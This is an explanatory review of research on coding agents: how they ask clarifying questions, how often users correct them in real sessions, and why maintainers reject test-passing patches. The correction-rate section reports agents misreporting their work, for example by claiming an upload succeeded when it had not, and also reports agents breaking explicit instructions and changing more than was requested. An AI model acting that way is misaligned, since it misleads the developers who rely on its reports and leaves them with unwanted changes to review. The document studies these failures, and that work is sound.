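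Opus sent 93% of its first questions to the right person but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. This was partly because it never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent no messages and learned about 2% of what its colleagues knew. Opus also often failed to meet the requirements it did obtain. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% failed even though the agent knew about the requirement.

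GPT-5.6 Terra played all the colleagues, and real colleagues might respond differently. *CoworkerBench* (2026) points out that SWE-CoWork's colleagues answer questions that supply enough context, which an agent can't count on in a busy office. The detailed analysis also covers only Opus, and another model classified Opus's behaviour.

An all-or-nothing criterion doesn't always produce such low scores. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) describes 56 simulated nine-hour workdays, each with 15 simulated colleagues. An agent solves a day only if it completes every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. The tasks are office duties and a cross-department project rather than 3,000-line features, and the leading models are also different, so it is unclear how much of the gap between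 the two benchmarks comes from the tasks and how much from the models.

### When a question is worth asking

A question takes up the user's attention, and the user may have handed over the job precisely to avoid thinking about it. Let q be the chance that the agent's assumption is wrong, k the time the user would lose by discovering and repairing the mistake later, u the chance that the user can answer, and a the time the question takes, including the interruption. Asking saves time on average if

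u × q × k > a.

Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of picking the wrong date for the shop's export, the repair would take an hour, and the owner can certainly answer. Asking would avoid an average of 18 minutes of repair work, so a two-minute question is worth asking. If the agent is equally unsure about the colour of the button, which takes a minute to change, asking would avoid an average of only 18 seconds of work, and the agent should just pick a colour. If the answer is in the code, the agent can look it up instead of asking the owner.

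Pushing an agent to ask questions can backfire, as the results for Claude Sonnet 3.5 show. Moving from neutral to moderate encouragement cut its missed questions from 81% to 9%, but it then asked about 24% of the issues that were already complete. Strong encouragement raised that figure to 36% without further reducing missed questions.

The number of questions an agent asks is also a poor guide to how much it learns. To estimate the information gained, Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared numerical representations of what the agent knew before and after its questions. Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.02 questions per task and scored 0.179, while Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.03 and scored 0.171. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked about what they couldn't find there, such as the behaviour the user expected. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about implementation details that the person reporting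 a bug would be unlikely to know. Qwen sometimes asked which files to change, received the answer, and then searched the code for them anyway.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) tries to establish which questions are worth the user's time. Across 700 underspecified programming tasks, it estimates the importance of each category of missing information by its Shapley value, the average change in success from adding that category to each possible combination of the others. A category therefore scores low if the agent could have managed without it. The paper also examines which questions a simulated user can answer. It warns that too many questions can hurt the agent as well as the user, because irrelevant answers clutter the information the agent works from and offset whatever it gains from asking.

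Researchers have tried several ways of making agents more selective about the questions they ask. ClarifyGPT has a model write several programs for the same request and asks about the points where they behave differently. For the shop's export, a program that used order dates and one that used payment dates would give different results for order A. *CONTRA* reports that this method asks many unnecessary questions. Its own method looks for questions whose answers would change what the program does. It measures success by F1, which combines the share of necessary questions that the agent asks with the share of the agent's questions that are necessary. An agent therefore scores badly if it asks too few questions or too many. CONTRA had the highest F1 of the methods compared on all four models tested, and it beat the harnesses Claude Code and OpenHands when they ran the same model.

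*CLEAT* (2026) trains an agent to weigh the value of asking a question. On IN3, a set of general instructions, the trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague ones. Across both vague and clear instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask 83.95% of the time. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially in this accuracy, so a high rate of asking is weak evidence by itself that an agent asks when it should.

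Better questions do not guarantee better software, as the SWE-CoWork results suggest. *SWE-Clar* (2026) therefore scores an agent's understanding of the requirements separately from the program it builds. The agent interviews a simulated client about a new program, and a supervising model checks each of the client's replies before the agent sees it. The agent then answers questions about the requirements and builds the program. A low score on the questions suggests that the agent misunderstood the requirements, while a high score followed by a poor program suggests that it had trouble with the building. However, *SWE-Clar* instructs the agent to clarify critical details, and *ClarEval* (2026), which also measures how efficiently agents ask, tells them to ask when an instruction is ambiguous. Neither shows whether an agent would ask without being told to.

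An agent can also state its assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) classifies research agents' responses to vague queries and separates this one from asking a question and from showing no sign of having noticed the problem. The shop's agent could have written at the top of its summary that it had used order dates and could switch to payment dates. The owner would have read one more line without being interrupted. That would probably have been enough for a small export, but it works less well if the agent runs for hours before the owner sees the line, or if it does something the owner can't undo.

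## Corrections, rewriting and discarded code in real sessions

When an agent guesses wrong without asking, its user has to notice the mistake and get it fixed. The most detailed public record of this correction work is *SWE-chat*, a dataset that Stanford researchers released in April 2026 and have since expanded. By September it contained almost 18,000 sessions, in which 589 developers working on more than 700 public repositories sent their agents over 229,000 prompts. The developers were doing their own work, so the data shows what they objected to and threw away.

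### Tracing each line to its author

All the developers had installed a tool from the company Entire and agreed to publish their logs. Scarlett (2026), in *The Entire CLI*, explains that the tool saves temporary snapshots of the code during a session. When the developer commits a change (saves it to the project's permanent history), the tool writes a lasting record of the prompts, the agent's replies and the edits. An identifier in the commit message links the code to this record.

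According to Danjou's *How Entire Works Under the Hood*, the tool separates the user's edits from the agent's by taking a snapshot each time the user sends a prompt, before the agent starts working. It credits the user with anything that has changed since the agent last stopped. In Danjou's example, the agent wrote 150 lines and the user added 25, so the agent's share is 150/175, or 85.7%.

This record doesn't show how often the agent rewrote its own code, so *SWE-chat* reconstructs that from the agent's edits. It replays every edit in order, tags each line as already there or introduced by the agent, and compares the result with the commit. It could match sessions to commits unambiguously in only 47.7% of cases, and its figures on discarded code and cost come from those sessions.

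A line counts as surviving if it reaches the commit, even if the developer deletes it the next day. Entire doesn't try to assign a permanent author to each line, because later merges and edits move, split and rewrite lines.

### What happens to 1,000 lines

The researchers calculate two rates:

coding efficiency = agent's lines in the commit / all lines the agent wrote

code survival = agent's lines in the commit / agent's lines left after its own rewriting

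Coding efficiency was 59.4% and code survival was 65.4%. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 lines, and they meet the average fate.

| What happened to the lines | Number |
|---|---|
| The agent overwrote them | 81 |
| The user deleted them | 298 |
| The user changed them | 27 |
| They reached the commit | 594 |

Coding efficiency is 594/1,000, or 59.4%. Code survival excludes the 81 lines that the agent overwrote, so it is 594/919, or 64.6%. The published survival figure is slightly higher, perhaps because the researchers averaged over commits instead of pooling all the lines.

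Users deleted eleven times as many lines as they edited, so they mostly either kept the agent's code unchanged or deleted it. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand, and in 92 of them the code did not reappear in the commit in any form. Agents typically overwrote their own code after a user had told them to redo something, so the 81 overwritten lines also partly reflect users' objections.

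Discarded code isn't always wasted, though. An agent might write a short script to locate a bug, and the user would have no reason to commit the script afterwards, but coding efficiency would count every line as lost. Code can also be kept because nobody read it. Efficiency was higher, at 65.0%, in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the committed code, and the researchers point out that this could mean either better code or less scrutiny.

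The April release of *SWE-chat* had 6,000 sessions and a coding efficiency of only 44.3%. Agents may have improved since then, but the sample also changed. The number of repositories rose from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

### How often users object

The researchers call a message "pushback" when the user redirects the agent, rejects its work or reports that something is broken. One user pointed out a data field the agent had overlooked. Another undid a commit and asked for a completely different approach. A third sent a screenshot showing that a feature still didn't work after the agent said it had fixed it.

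A turn is one user prompt and the agent's response to it. In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in about 46% of turns and interrupted the agent in 4.5%. One user, for example, asked for an edit to a README file and interrupted when the agent ran installation commands instead. Users pushed back or interrupted in 50.2% of turns overall, roughly sixteen times the share in which the agent stopped to ask a question (about 3%).

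A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each prompt and the conversation before it, then labelled any pushback. To test the model, two of the researchers first labelled 90 prompts independently. They agreed on whether a prompt was pushback for 94.4% of prompts and settled the rest by discussion. Adding ten practice examples gave them 100 reference labels. The model matched 79 of these on whether the prompt was pushback and 67 on the kind of pushback. GPT-5.4 did slightly better, with 83 and 74, but would have cost much more to run on the whole dataset.

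If the model also mislabeled one in five of the remaining prompts, the true rate of pushback could be anywhere from about 25%, if all its mistakes were false alarms, to about 67%, if they were all misses. The two kinds of mistake probably partly cancel out, but 46% is still a rough estimate.

A stricter definition gives a much lower figure. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for episodes in which the developer's messages showed that the agent had not done what the developer wanted. Their data included 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat. One model pass flagged possible episodes, and a second rejected 46% of them because the conversation didn't support them. In some of the rejected episodes, the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

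Tang and colleagues found 0.051 episodes per user turn in command-line tools like Claude Code, or about one every twenty turns, and 0.132 in programming editors. The rate in SWE-chat is about nine times the command-line rate, partly because SWE-chat counts three messages about the same bug as three instances of pushback, while Tang and colleagues count them as one episode. A figure for how often users correct an agent therefore means little unless the reader knows what was counted.

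Correction rates also vary from project to project. *Between the Commits* (2026) reports that corrections were much rarer in one codebase written entirely by AI than in earlier editor chats. It suggests that agents may have become better at following instructions.

### How sessions full of corrections can succeed

*SWE-chat* had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate each session's success from 0 to 100. The model gave 87.5% of sessions a score of 50 or more, even though users objected in about half of all turns.

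This is partly because pushback is measured per turn, while success is rated for the whole session. Sessions average about 13 prompts, although a few long ones raise the average. A user could object six times in a 13-prompt session and still end up with working code.

The threshold of 50 is also low. Under the rating instructions, a session scores 50 to 69 if it made meaningful progress but left a significant part unfinished or contained a known defect. Only a score of 70 or more means the agent met the user's main goal. The ratings are fairly rough. On a measure that equals 1 when two raters give identical scores, agreement between the two human raters was 0.50, and agreement between the model and their combined ratings was 0.60.

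Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, shows how much the success rate depends on what counts as success. When users had at least intermediate knowledge of the task, a model judged 91% to 92% of sessions at least partly successful, but only 28% to 33% were full successes with firm evidence, such as passing tests or a commit. The true success rate probably lies in between, because a user who asks for an explanation and gets a good one may leave no such evidence.

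In the same study, some sessions ran into trouble, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user. Of these, 80% to 81% still ended in at least partial success when the user had intermediate or greater expertise, compared with 60% when the user was a novice.

Many corrections don't follow a failure by the agent. Someone designing a web page may not know what they want until they see a first version. SWE-chat's definition of pushback includes changes of mind, and gives the example "on second thought, skip the tests". Work on user interfaces had one of the two highest pushback rates among the 20 topics in the data, at 74%, as one might expect when users judge the result by eye.

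In Claude Code, an agent can present a finished plan before it changes any code. This step accounts for 0.1% of all the agent's actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. A user who redirects the agent at that point has spent a little time reading a plan and has no code to undo.

Correcting an agent can also take less time than writing a complete request. One user might spend ten minutes on a thorough request and make no corrections, while another spends two minutes on a short request and four minutes on five corrections. If they take equally long to review the result, the second user spends four minutes less in total. Ranking the sessions by number of corrections would still put the second user's session last.

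But a lot of pushback follows real failures. In Tang and colleagues' command-line sessions, the agent broke an explicit instruction in 49% of episodes and misreported its own work in 27%, for example by claiming that an upload had succeeded when it hadn't. A user who has to repeat an instruction gains nothing from the exchange. About 90% of all episodes only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust, without damaging the code or the system. Tang and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the agents are safe, because developers were catching the problems. The agent fixed the problem after pushback in 91% of the cases where the conversation showed the outcome.

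Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about supervising agents. The developers typically stepped in when an agent had misunderstood the task, chosen an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had requested. Most said agents reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. A count of corrections doesn't measure that effort, because a developer can watch an agent closely for twenty minutes without typing anything.

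A more informative count would separate messages that give the agent new information from those that repeat an instruction or report a defect. Even then, a fair comparison of two agents would need the same users and tasks. This is one reason researchers have begun to replay recorded sessions with other agents, as in *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026).

### Cost, time and security

*SWE-chat* divides sessions into three modes according to who wrote the committed code. In human-only sessions, the agent wrote none of it, though it may have explained code or helped with debugging. In "vibe coding" sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of it. Collaborative sessions are everything in between. The share of vibe coding sessions rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in the most recent months.

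| | Human-only | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all sessions | 25.0% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Coding efficiency | – | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Median cost per 100 committed lines | $1.33 | $0.92 | $2.71 |
| Median time per 100 committed lines | 7.6 min | 5.5 min | 10.7 min |
| Security warnings per 1,000 added lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Vibe coding was worst on cost, time and security, but this doesn't show that the same job would have been cheaper or safer in another mode, because developers chose how to work and probably chose differently for different jobs. Vibe coding still cost more after the researchers adjusted for the type of request and project, but they didn't adjust for the difficulty of the job or the skill of the user.

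The cost measure is also biased, because it divides the agent's cost by all the committed lines, whoever wrote them. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines for $2 and the user commits them, at a cost of $2 per 100 lines. If the user then writes another 100 lines by hand and adds them to the same commit, the cost falls to $1 per 100 lines, although the agent was no cheaper and the user did more work. Similarly, the time measure leaves out any coding the user did before or after the session. These omissions make the modes that use more human labour look better.

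To look for security problems, the researchers ran Semgrep, which searches code for known risky patterns, before and after each commit and counted the new warnings. Two rules produced 46% of them. One concerns how a project refers to outside automation scripts, and the other how JavaScript code builds file paths. A warning means only that the code matches a risky pattern, and an attacker may not be able to exploit that code.

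The size of the security gap is also doubtful. The overall rate is 0.13 warnings per 1,000 lines, barely above the human-only rate. If that figure pools the three modes, vibe coding can account for only a few per cent of the added lines, even though it made up 41% of sessions. The other commits must then have been far larger, perhaps because some contained copied or machine-generated files, which would lower their warning rate. These numbers are weak evidence that people who don't read their agent's code let through four times as many risky patterns, though it is plausible that they let through more.

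### Why Anthropic's figures differ

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 500,000 Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, and reports that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026). In SWE-chat, by contrast, the corresponding averages are about 3% and 4.5%, and the Stanford researchers called the low rate of agent stops surprising.

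Different definitions probably explain much of this. SWE-chat appears to count only the times Claude Code used a special tool to ask the user a question, so a question at the end of an ordinary reply would not count. Anthropic had Claude read the sessions and work out why the agent had stopped. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%). Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

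The 16.4% also covers only the hardest tasks, while SWE-chat's 3% is an average that includes simple requests such as committing a file. When SWE-chat users asked the agent to write or change code, it stopped to ask a question in 6.8% of turns. The two groups of users also differ. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, keeps the sessions private, so outsiders can't apply SWE-chat's definition to them and check how much of the gap would be left.

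The two sources agree more closely on interruptions. Anthropic found that new users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without asking permission in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble, so a product team that treated every interruption as a complaint would misread some of its most committed users. Users' reasons for interrupting also suggest that not every interruption is a complaint. In 32% of cases they were supplying missing context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

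Fewer interventions can still be a good sign if results do not get worse. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled.

### Who is missing from the data

The developers in *SWE-chat* were early users of a new tool who worked in public repositories and volunteered to publish their sessions. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repositories, and about 69% used Claude Code. Agents might do worse on a company's old, undocumented code, or better on its well-organised internal libraries.

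Abandoned sessions are a more serious gap. If a user gives up and commits nothing, the session never reaches the dataset, so some of the worst failures are missing. Success ratings average 73.2, but the researchers estimate that the average would fall to 65.9 if 10% of all sessions were abandoned and deserved a score of zero, and to 51.2 if 30% were. Including the discarded code from abandoned sessions would also lower coding efficiency, from 59.4% to 53.5% if those sessions produced a tenth of all agent-written code.

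Nobody knows how often users give up on a session. The closest evidence is in Anthropic's study of expertise, which counts a troubled session as abandoned if it failed and the agent wrote no code. By that measure, novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions and everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%. These figures exclude users who gave up after the agent had written some code.

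## Code that passes the tests but that reviewers would reject

Code reviewers have to explain why they reject code, while logs of real sessions usually show only how much agent-written code users throw away. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed agents' patches as they would any other pull request. Most of the patches had passed the SWE-bench tests. After allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' judgements, METR estimates that they would have rejected about half of the patches that passed.

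### How the review worked

METR recruited four maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from the Python testing tool pytest. Their projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 that had passed the automatic grader and 31 that had failed it, along with 47 reference patches. The AI-written patches came from Epoch AI's runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

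METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood before the fix, and didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an agent had written the patch. A maintainer could still have guessed from the style, or recognised an old fix. For each patch, the maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason, and estimated how close it was to something they would merge. METR had removed the agents' leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, both of which helped the agents.

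The main analysis counts every patch that failed the grader as rejected. This would be unfair if the grader often failed good patches, so METR had maintainers review the 31 failed patches. These patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one issue.

### Allowing for inconsistent reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 32 of the 47 human-written reference patches (68%), although the projects had merged all of them. A flawless agent might therefore have scored about 68% too. To correct for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%, because the maintainers accepted its patches half as often as the reference patches. The grader's pass rates needed no correction, since every reference patch passes.

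The adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the pass rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The gap in the three projects was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, nobody can tell whether pytest has stricter standards or had a stricter reviewer.

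Dividing by 0.68 is the right correction if the maintainers reject 32% of good patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. If they also accept some bad patches, the adjusted scores are too high. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. A standard confidence interval runs from 55% to 81%, so a raw score of 34% could become anything from 42% to 62% after adjustment. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty, but even the top of that range would leave a clear gap for most models.

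METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. For GPT-5, the figures were 39 and 2 minutes. These estimates are shaky because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, and METR trusts only the broad conclusion that the tests greatly overstate the horizon.

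### Why the maintainers said no

Maintainers could reject a patch for three main reasons: it didn't fix the reported problem, it fixed the problem but broke other code, or it worked but was badly written, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied between models.

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But more of its patches also passed the tests without, in the maintainers' view, solving the problem.
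- Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its progress was mostly in patches that would previously have failed the tests and now failed only on code quality.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly by writing better code.
- GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

The pass rates gave almost no hint of GPT-5's weakness. It had 61 patches that passed the tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63.

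Reviewers reject some patches for functional errors that better tests could have caught. *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment in which 7.8% of patches that counted as solved failed tests written by the projects' developers, and 29.6% behaved differently from the reference patch. A difference in behaviour isn't always a mistake, since the request may have left the choice open. Researchers have begun to fill gaps in existing tests. In *TestJack* (2026), for instance, an agent audits a benchmark task by adding a few targeted tests to the original ones.

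Better tests would close part of METR's gap, but they would do little about the patches that work and are badly written.

### What METR's study leaves open

METR gave the agents one attempt and no feedback. A human contributor would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again, so METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't produce acceptable code. The maintainers also reviewed the code without continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that a project runs on every proposed change. The study covers one benchmark, one harness and models released no later than September 2025.

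There is only weak evidence that the gap between pass rates and acceptance rates was widening. Pass rates rose 9.6 points a year faster, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference could be chance. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn acceptance rates rose faster than pass rates.

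METR's *Research Update* (2025) had reported a smaller version seven months earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's own staff, rather than maintainers, reviewed 15 of the patches and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one got the core function wrong.

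The reviewers estimated that the four would take 26 minutes each to fix and that all 15 would take an average of 42 minutes. The original developers had needed about 78 minutes per task. By these rough figures, a patch that isn't mergeable can still be useful, since starting from the agent's patch would save time on average if writing the request and understanding the patch took less than 36 minutes. The result is harsher than the one from 2026 partly because the tasks were much bigger. The reference patches changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later sample.

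### Benchmarks that grade quality

Nobody seems to have repeated METR's blind review with 2026 models. The closest work is a group of new benchmarks with graders designed to reflect reviewers' judgement.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode in June. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 projects, spending over 40 hours on each. The grader combines several kinds of check.

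| Question | Check |
|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | Run hidden tests. On open-ended tasks a language model first adapts them to the names and wording the agent chose |
| Does it break anything or violate the project's style rules? | Run the project's own build and style commands |
| Are the agent's own tests any good? | Run them on the old code, where they must fail |
| Does it change only what it needs to? | Limit which files and how many lines it may change |
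| Is the code well written? | A model judge applies the maintainer's criteria |

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets an ordinary rubric score. The FrontierCode figures in late-2026 launch comparisons, such as GPT-6 Astra's 42.8%, are averages of these scores, not shares of tasks solved.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks with 43% more blockers. Many of the added criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the user reports a bug that also exists in a neighbouring part of the code, the agent should fix it in both places. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% on the previous version to 45.5%, and Grok 4.7's fell from 47.6% to 28.6%. It isn't clear how much of the drop comes from the stricter standards and how much from the larger tasks.

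FrontierCode's single score also doesn't distinguish faulty code from working code that a maintainer wouldn't accept. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* separates the two. An agent gets a "basic" solve if its code passes all the functional tests. A "tasteful" solve also requires the code to pass checks on length, fit with the project's practices and quality relative to an expert's solution. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* page includes these results, all from the same small harness.

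| Model | Basic solves | Tasteful solves |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 44.2% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 35.8% | 17.9% |

The three models' order on tests alone is the reverse of their order on tests and taste together. That may be luck, because the percentages look like shares of 95 runs, and if so, only three runs separate the top and bottom of the last column. But each model lost at least half of its solves to the quality checks, which is far too many to be chance. None of the three was near the top of the leaderboard, but according to Snorkel AI's *Press releases* (2026), even the best models at the benchmark's launch in July failed more than 75% of the time to produce a correct and tasteful solution.

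Other benchmarks give quality less weight. *SWE Atlas* (2026) asks agents to write tests and records whether they follow the project's conventions, but this doesn't affect whether the agent passes. The quality judge in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* rates clarity, design and fit with the repository from 0 to 2, where 0 means a problem serious enough to block a merge. It keeps these ratings separate from whether the code meets the requirements.

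All of these benchmarks use model judges, whereas METR's study used people. A judge that compares a patch with one expert solution may mark down a good patch for being different. Cognition tries to prevent this by having each task's author write a valid alternative solution and check that the rubric accepts it. It reports 81% fewer grading errors than on other leading benchmarks, but it made that comparison itself and keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't check it. A set of patches graded by both the judge and a few maintainers who hadn't written the rubric would settle the matter.

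### Patches that are longer than they need to be

One common fault in working code is that there is too much of it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, compared agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified with the reference patches. They kept only the tasks that the agent had solved, and removed new files, tests and anything that wasn't Python, so that stray scripts and documentation wouldn't count. Then they calculated

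bloat ratio = characters in the agent's patch / characters in the reference patch.

The average ratio was above 1 for every model and higher for newer models. It was almost unrelated to how many tasks the model solved. For every model, more than 15% of the successful patches were over 1.5 times as long as the reference.

The ratio exaggerates the problem on small fixes. The reference patch for the Django username bug changes two lines, so an agent that changed four might score 2 while adding no more than a few seconds to the review. But removing new files hides any unnecessary ones the agent created.

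Wang and colleagues also had two small language models say why the longer patches were longer. A patch could have several causes.

| Cause | Share of the longer patches |
|---|---|
| Wordy code for the same fix | About 60% |
| Changes beyond what the task needed | 50–65% |
| Checks and error handling that the reference did without | 20–30% |
| Too many comments | 20–30% |
| Needless abstractions, such as new classes or settings | About 10% |

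The judges had to assume that the reference patch was the best solution and name at least one cause, so they could never answer that the extra code was worth having. This probably makes the shares too high, but the order of the causes is believable. Plain wordiness and unrequested changes seem to be much more common than elaborate architecture.

An extreme case of unrequested change is a patch for a problem that no longer exists. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gives agents issues that someone has already resolved, where the right response is to leave the code alone, and concludes that agents are poor at judging when to act.

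### What eleven lines cost when two would do

Suppose the shop owner who wanted the export for the accountant now asks the agent to leave out cancelled orders. The agent writes this:

```python
class OrderFilter:
    def __init__(self, excluded=None):
        self.excluded = excluded or ["cancelled"]

    def keep(self, order):
        try:
            return order.status not in self.excluded
        except AttributeError:
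            return False

def export_rows(orders, order_filter=None):
    order_filter = order_filter or OrderFilter()
    return [row(o) for o in orders if order_filter.keep(o)]
```

A developer who knew the project might have written this:

```python
def export_rows(orders):
    return [row(o) for o in orders if o.status != "cancelled"]
```

A test with one paid order and one cancelled order passes on both. The difference appears when someone has to review the change.

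1. The reviewer can check the short version at a glance. In the long one, they have to follow the code from the function to the class and back to see which orders it keeps.
2. They have to work out what the error handling is for. If an order ever lacked a status, the short version would crash and somebody would look into it. The long version would silently drop the order, and the accountant's total would be wrong.
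3. They have to check an option that nobody requested. The class lets other code choose which orders to exclude. But if someone passes an empty list, meaning that nothing should be excluded, Python treats the empty list as if it were missing and the cancelled orders still disappear.
4. They have to write all this down, wait for a new version and read that too.

If the reviewer misses these problems or lets them go, whoever maintains the shop has to deal with them. Each developer who edits the export has to understand the class first. Once another part of the shop uses the option, removing it means changing that part as well. If the extra code takes up five minutes of the reviewer's time and two minutes for each of ten later developers, the total is 25 minutes, for a change that would have taken a few minutes by hand.

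One task in METR's earlier study was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji in half. The agent's version has about 75 lines and the human's has 41, not counting blank ones. The agent added three checks on the inputs and a helper function that finds every possible cutting point in the text, whereas the human's code stops once it reaches the end of the piece. The agent also added a check for a count of zero immediately after setting that count to at least one. The check can never have any effect, but a reviewer has to think for a moment to be sure.

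There is some evidence that patch size matters to real projects, too. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites a study of 33,000 pull requests by agents, in which the unmerged ones tended to be larger and failed automatic checks more often. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which examines agents' attempts to make software faster, projects more often accepted small fixes that removed code than large ones that added new machinery. Neither result shows that a shorter version of the same patch would have been merged, because large patches also tend to come from hard tasks.

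### Whether it's only a matter of taste

A critic named Ritter told LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, that the quality failures in METR's study probably reflect the maintainers' subjectivity, since good style "comes down to the maintainer's opinion". This is partly true. The maintainers rejected 32% of patches that their own projects had merged, but on average they rated these reference patches 90% of the way to acceptable, and the remaining 10% may well be a matter of opinion.

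Even when METR lowered the bar and counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to acceptable, scores were roughly half of what the tests implied. This suggests that most of the rejections were not over minor complaints. A maintainer's opinion isn't arbitrary either, because the maintainer will have to work with the code.

Some cases come close to pure taste. One FrontierCode task asks for a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that the program should use for every warning it prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the same place. The user sees the same output, but the maintainer made this a blocker because if someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line will go there. That is a fair reason to request a change, though another maintainer might have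 merged the patch and fixed it afterwards. A buyer who runs a small internal tool could reasonably ignore such a rule. METR points out that the projects in its 2025 research were large and mature, and that many others don't need the same standards.

A better objection is that quality is easy to fix, either by telling the agent what the project wants or by having it clean up its work, but the evidence so far is mixed. METR itself thinks better prompting would probably solve many of the problems. FrontierCode's prompts already include the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, just as a rule file would, and strong models still failed many of the tasks. But the published scores don't show how many of those failures were about style. The guidelines for the logging task also didn't mention warnings that run over several lines. Someone could add a rule about that, but usually only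 after a reviewer has run into the problem.

A second pass looks more promising. A harness could have the agent reread its patch, delete whatever the request didn't need and rerun the tests before the user saw it. This would take computing time but hardly any of the user's time. METR didn't try this, but a simple experiment could give the agents the maintainers' comments, let them revise, and send the patches back to the same maintainers. If most of the rejected patches became acceptable after one automatic revision, the 24-point gap would matter much less to users. But most of the reviewing work would remain if the maintainers had to explain each fault first.

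These standards may also matter less once agents maintain most code themselves. METR raised this possibility in 2025 but thought it fairly unlikely, because clear code and documentation seem to help any large project, whoever is working on it.

A reviewer's acceptance isn't enough by itself to show that a fix works, either. *Merged, Not Measured* re-ran 30 of the agents' performance fixes that projects had merged. Only 18 delivered the speed-up, while nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. For 28 of the merged fixes, the researchers could also run the accompanying tests on the old, slow code, and 17 of those fixes had tests that passed on it. In those cases, the reviewers had approved tests that could not have shown whether the fix worked. FrontierCode's check on the agent's own tests would catch this fault.

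## Research agents whose reports are hard to use or revise

A code reviewer can run the tests before reading a patch, but a research agent's report has no equivalent test. The user has to read it, decide which claims to rely on, open the sources behind those claims and judge whether the sources support them. The agent saves its user the work of writing, but a longer report takes longer to check, which uses up some of the time saved.

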